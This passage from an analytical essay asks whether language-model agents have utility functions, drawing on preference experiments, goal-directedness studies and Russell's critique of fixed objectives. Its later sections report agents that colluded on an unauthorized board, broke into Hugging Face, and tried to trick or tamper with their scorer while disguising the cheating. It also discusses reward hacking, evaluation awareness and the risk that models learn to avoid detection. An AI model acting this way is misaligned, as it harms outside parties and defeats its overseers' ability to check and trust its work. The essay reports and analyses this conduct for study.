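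Utility functions fitted the preferences of larger models better. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. Their utilities for gambles also came closer than smaller models' did to the probability-weighted average utility of the possible results, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires them to equal. When the largest models answered open questions, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

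Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own strongest preferences had been reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues found no sign that the models actively resisted such changes.

#### Reasons for doubt

Figures like the ten-to-one ratio depend heavily on the method. Mazeika and colleagues derived it by fitting the utility of $N$ lives in each country to a curve of the form $a\ln N+b$. If two countries have the same $a$ and their values of $b$ differ by 0.46, the exchange rate is $e^{0.46/a}$, which is about 1.6 when $a$ is 1 but about 10 when $a$ is 0.2. A model whose utilities rise only slightly with the number of lives can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate from a small difference between countries.

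How the method handles the order of the options also affects its results. If a model answers "A" whichever option is listed first, the method records an even split between the options, which looks like indifference. This is a reasonable way to cancel a bias towards the first option, but it can make a choice that changes with the order look like stable indifference.

Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examined this kind of instability in "Randomness, Not Representation" (2025). They asked language models survey questions about cultural values and varied details that should not matter, such as the format of the answers. The apparent values often shifted, and a model's answers on some topics poorly predicted its answers on others. They also re-examined the finding about lives in different countries and reported that it depended heavily on forcing the model to choose one option.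 Consistency within one format is evidence of structure, but it does not establish that the same preferences will appear in another format, let alone guide an agent's actions.

Tom Everitt and colleagues studied actions more directly in "Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" (2025), which measured how fully models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. In one kind of task, a model had to measure blocks with an unreliable instrument and then build a tower from them. The researchers tested the steps separately to calculate how well each model would do on the whole task if it fully used its abilities. Most models did worse than this, so lack of skill alone did not explain their failures. Encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be more persistent, but the method remains useful for distinguishing what a model can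 do from how fully it uses its abilities.

#### Whose preferences are they?

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested another reading in "Role play with large language models" (2023), in which a language model can play many characters and the helpful assistant is one of them. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game must stick to the object they first thought of, but a model need not have settled on one. If the user asks it to reveal the answer several times from the same point in the game, it may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies.

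Mazeika and colleagues' own work offers some support for this reading. To compare models with politicians, they had the language model Llama 3.3 simulate the preferences of individual American politicians. The same weights produced many sets of preferences, depending on the prompt. If a language-model agent has a utility function, that function seems to belong to the whole program, including the prompt, and not to the weights alone.

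*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses agents in a simulated town. A harness stores each agent's goals, plans and observations as sentences. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a stored sentence that guides behaviour in this way counts as a desire on most philosophical theories. An exception is the theory that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it. By the same reasoning, the coding agent desires to fix the shipping charge because the owner's request is in its context, and it would lose that desire if the harness deleted the request.

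An assistant described as a character can still cause harm. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a system playing a character who fears being switched off could do real damage if it can send emails or spend money. The rational agent framework evaluates an agent by what it does, so stealing a password counts the same whether or not the agent was playing a part.

### Does the critique of fixed objectives apply?

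Russell criticized machines that optimize an objective people supply in advance. Developers of language-model agents supply several, at different stages:

| Stage | What the developer fixes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Text to predict | The model picks up its writers' aims |
| Human feedback | Ratings of answers | It learns to please the raters |
| Automatic scoring | Tests of finished work | It learns to pass without doing the work |
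| Written principles | A document describing good conduct | The document is incomplete, or the model misreads it |

Imitation seems the least like the standard model, because a system that predicts text has no objective in the outside world. In 2023 Russell nevertheless warned that people write to persuade, to sell and to win affection, so a system that learns to write as they do may acquire similar goals and pursue them itself. He told CNN that he had asked Microsoft whether GPT-4 had goals of its own and was told that nobody had any idea. The later experiments on preferences provide a little evidence but do not settle the question.

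Training agents with automatic scoring follows the standard model almost unchanged. Li and colleagues describe a shift from imitating a stronger model towards reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries tasks and earns rewards. Beechey and colleagues assume that a single numerical reward can capture all of an agent's goals and purposes. Russell and Norvig warned against this assumption in the fourth edition of their textbook. Anthropic's experiments on reward hacking showed that this kind of reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat.

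The objective looks much less fixed once the agent reaches a user, because the model fills in a great deal that the user leaves out. If a shop owner asks it to stop customers from paying twice for shipping, it will normally infer that she doesn't want to abolish shipping charges. Older writing on AI safety worried about a household robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the cat. A current language model can infer that the family would object. This is real progress on the problem of stating objectives, since nobody had to explicitly rule out cooking the cat.

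Written principles rely on the same understanding. Anthropic rewrote the "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, the company mostly explains its reasons instead of listing rules, and asks the models not to undermine human oversight. Like an instruction in an assistance game, such a document gives the model incomplete information about what people want. But developers still have to train the model to follow it, which requires a way to score the model's behavior.

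Understanding what people want is also different from acting on it. In an assistance game, the machine must treat its interpretation as uncertain and ask when asking is worthwhile. Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether language models do this in 2025 by removing details from descriptions of software bugs. The models did considerably better when they asked the user for the missing information, but they were poor at telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, so they often did not know when to ask. Agents may have improved since. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that on the most complex tasks, its coding agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, though this doesn't show whether it asked at the right moments. Asking also depends on the harness, because an agent that runs unattended has nobody to ask.

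### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated what the agents had done and why. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

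The investigators read the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. The most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to trick it or tamper with it. The agents already had a way to get the answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would disqualify them for obvious cheating, and they spent much of their effort making the cheating look legitimate. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

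This case resembles Russell's argument about fixed objectives more closely than most of the earlier evidence does. The tasks were scored automatically, and the scoring gave no weight to an outside company's property. Access to that company's systems looked useful for scoring well, so hundreds of agents sought it. This behavior required no instinct for domination, as LeCun and Zador would have predicted, but the absence of one did not protect the company.

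The investigation cannot show that the agents had a utility function that ranked outcomes by score. A model's written reasoning may leave out part of what produced its behaviour. The investigators also looked almost entirely at one week of activity, most of it from a single internal model and roughly 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol. They did not study how training had led to the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigations of both the "motives" behind such incidents and the training and deployment conditions that gave rise to them.

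OpenAI has since built a test based on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. These are the developer's own figures for one kind of situation, so they are weak evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere.

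Any such improvement would also be hard to interpret. In its June evaluation, METR took some comfort in Sol's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR said it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It had already seen Sol reason about whether it was being evaluated. An agent function assigns an action to every possible history, so an agent could score perfectly on histories that look like tests and still behave in almost any way on those that don't.
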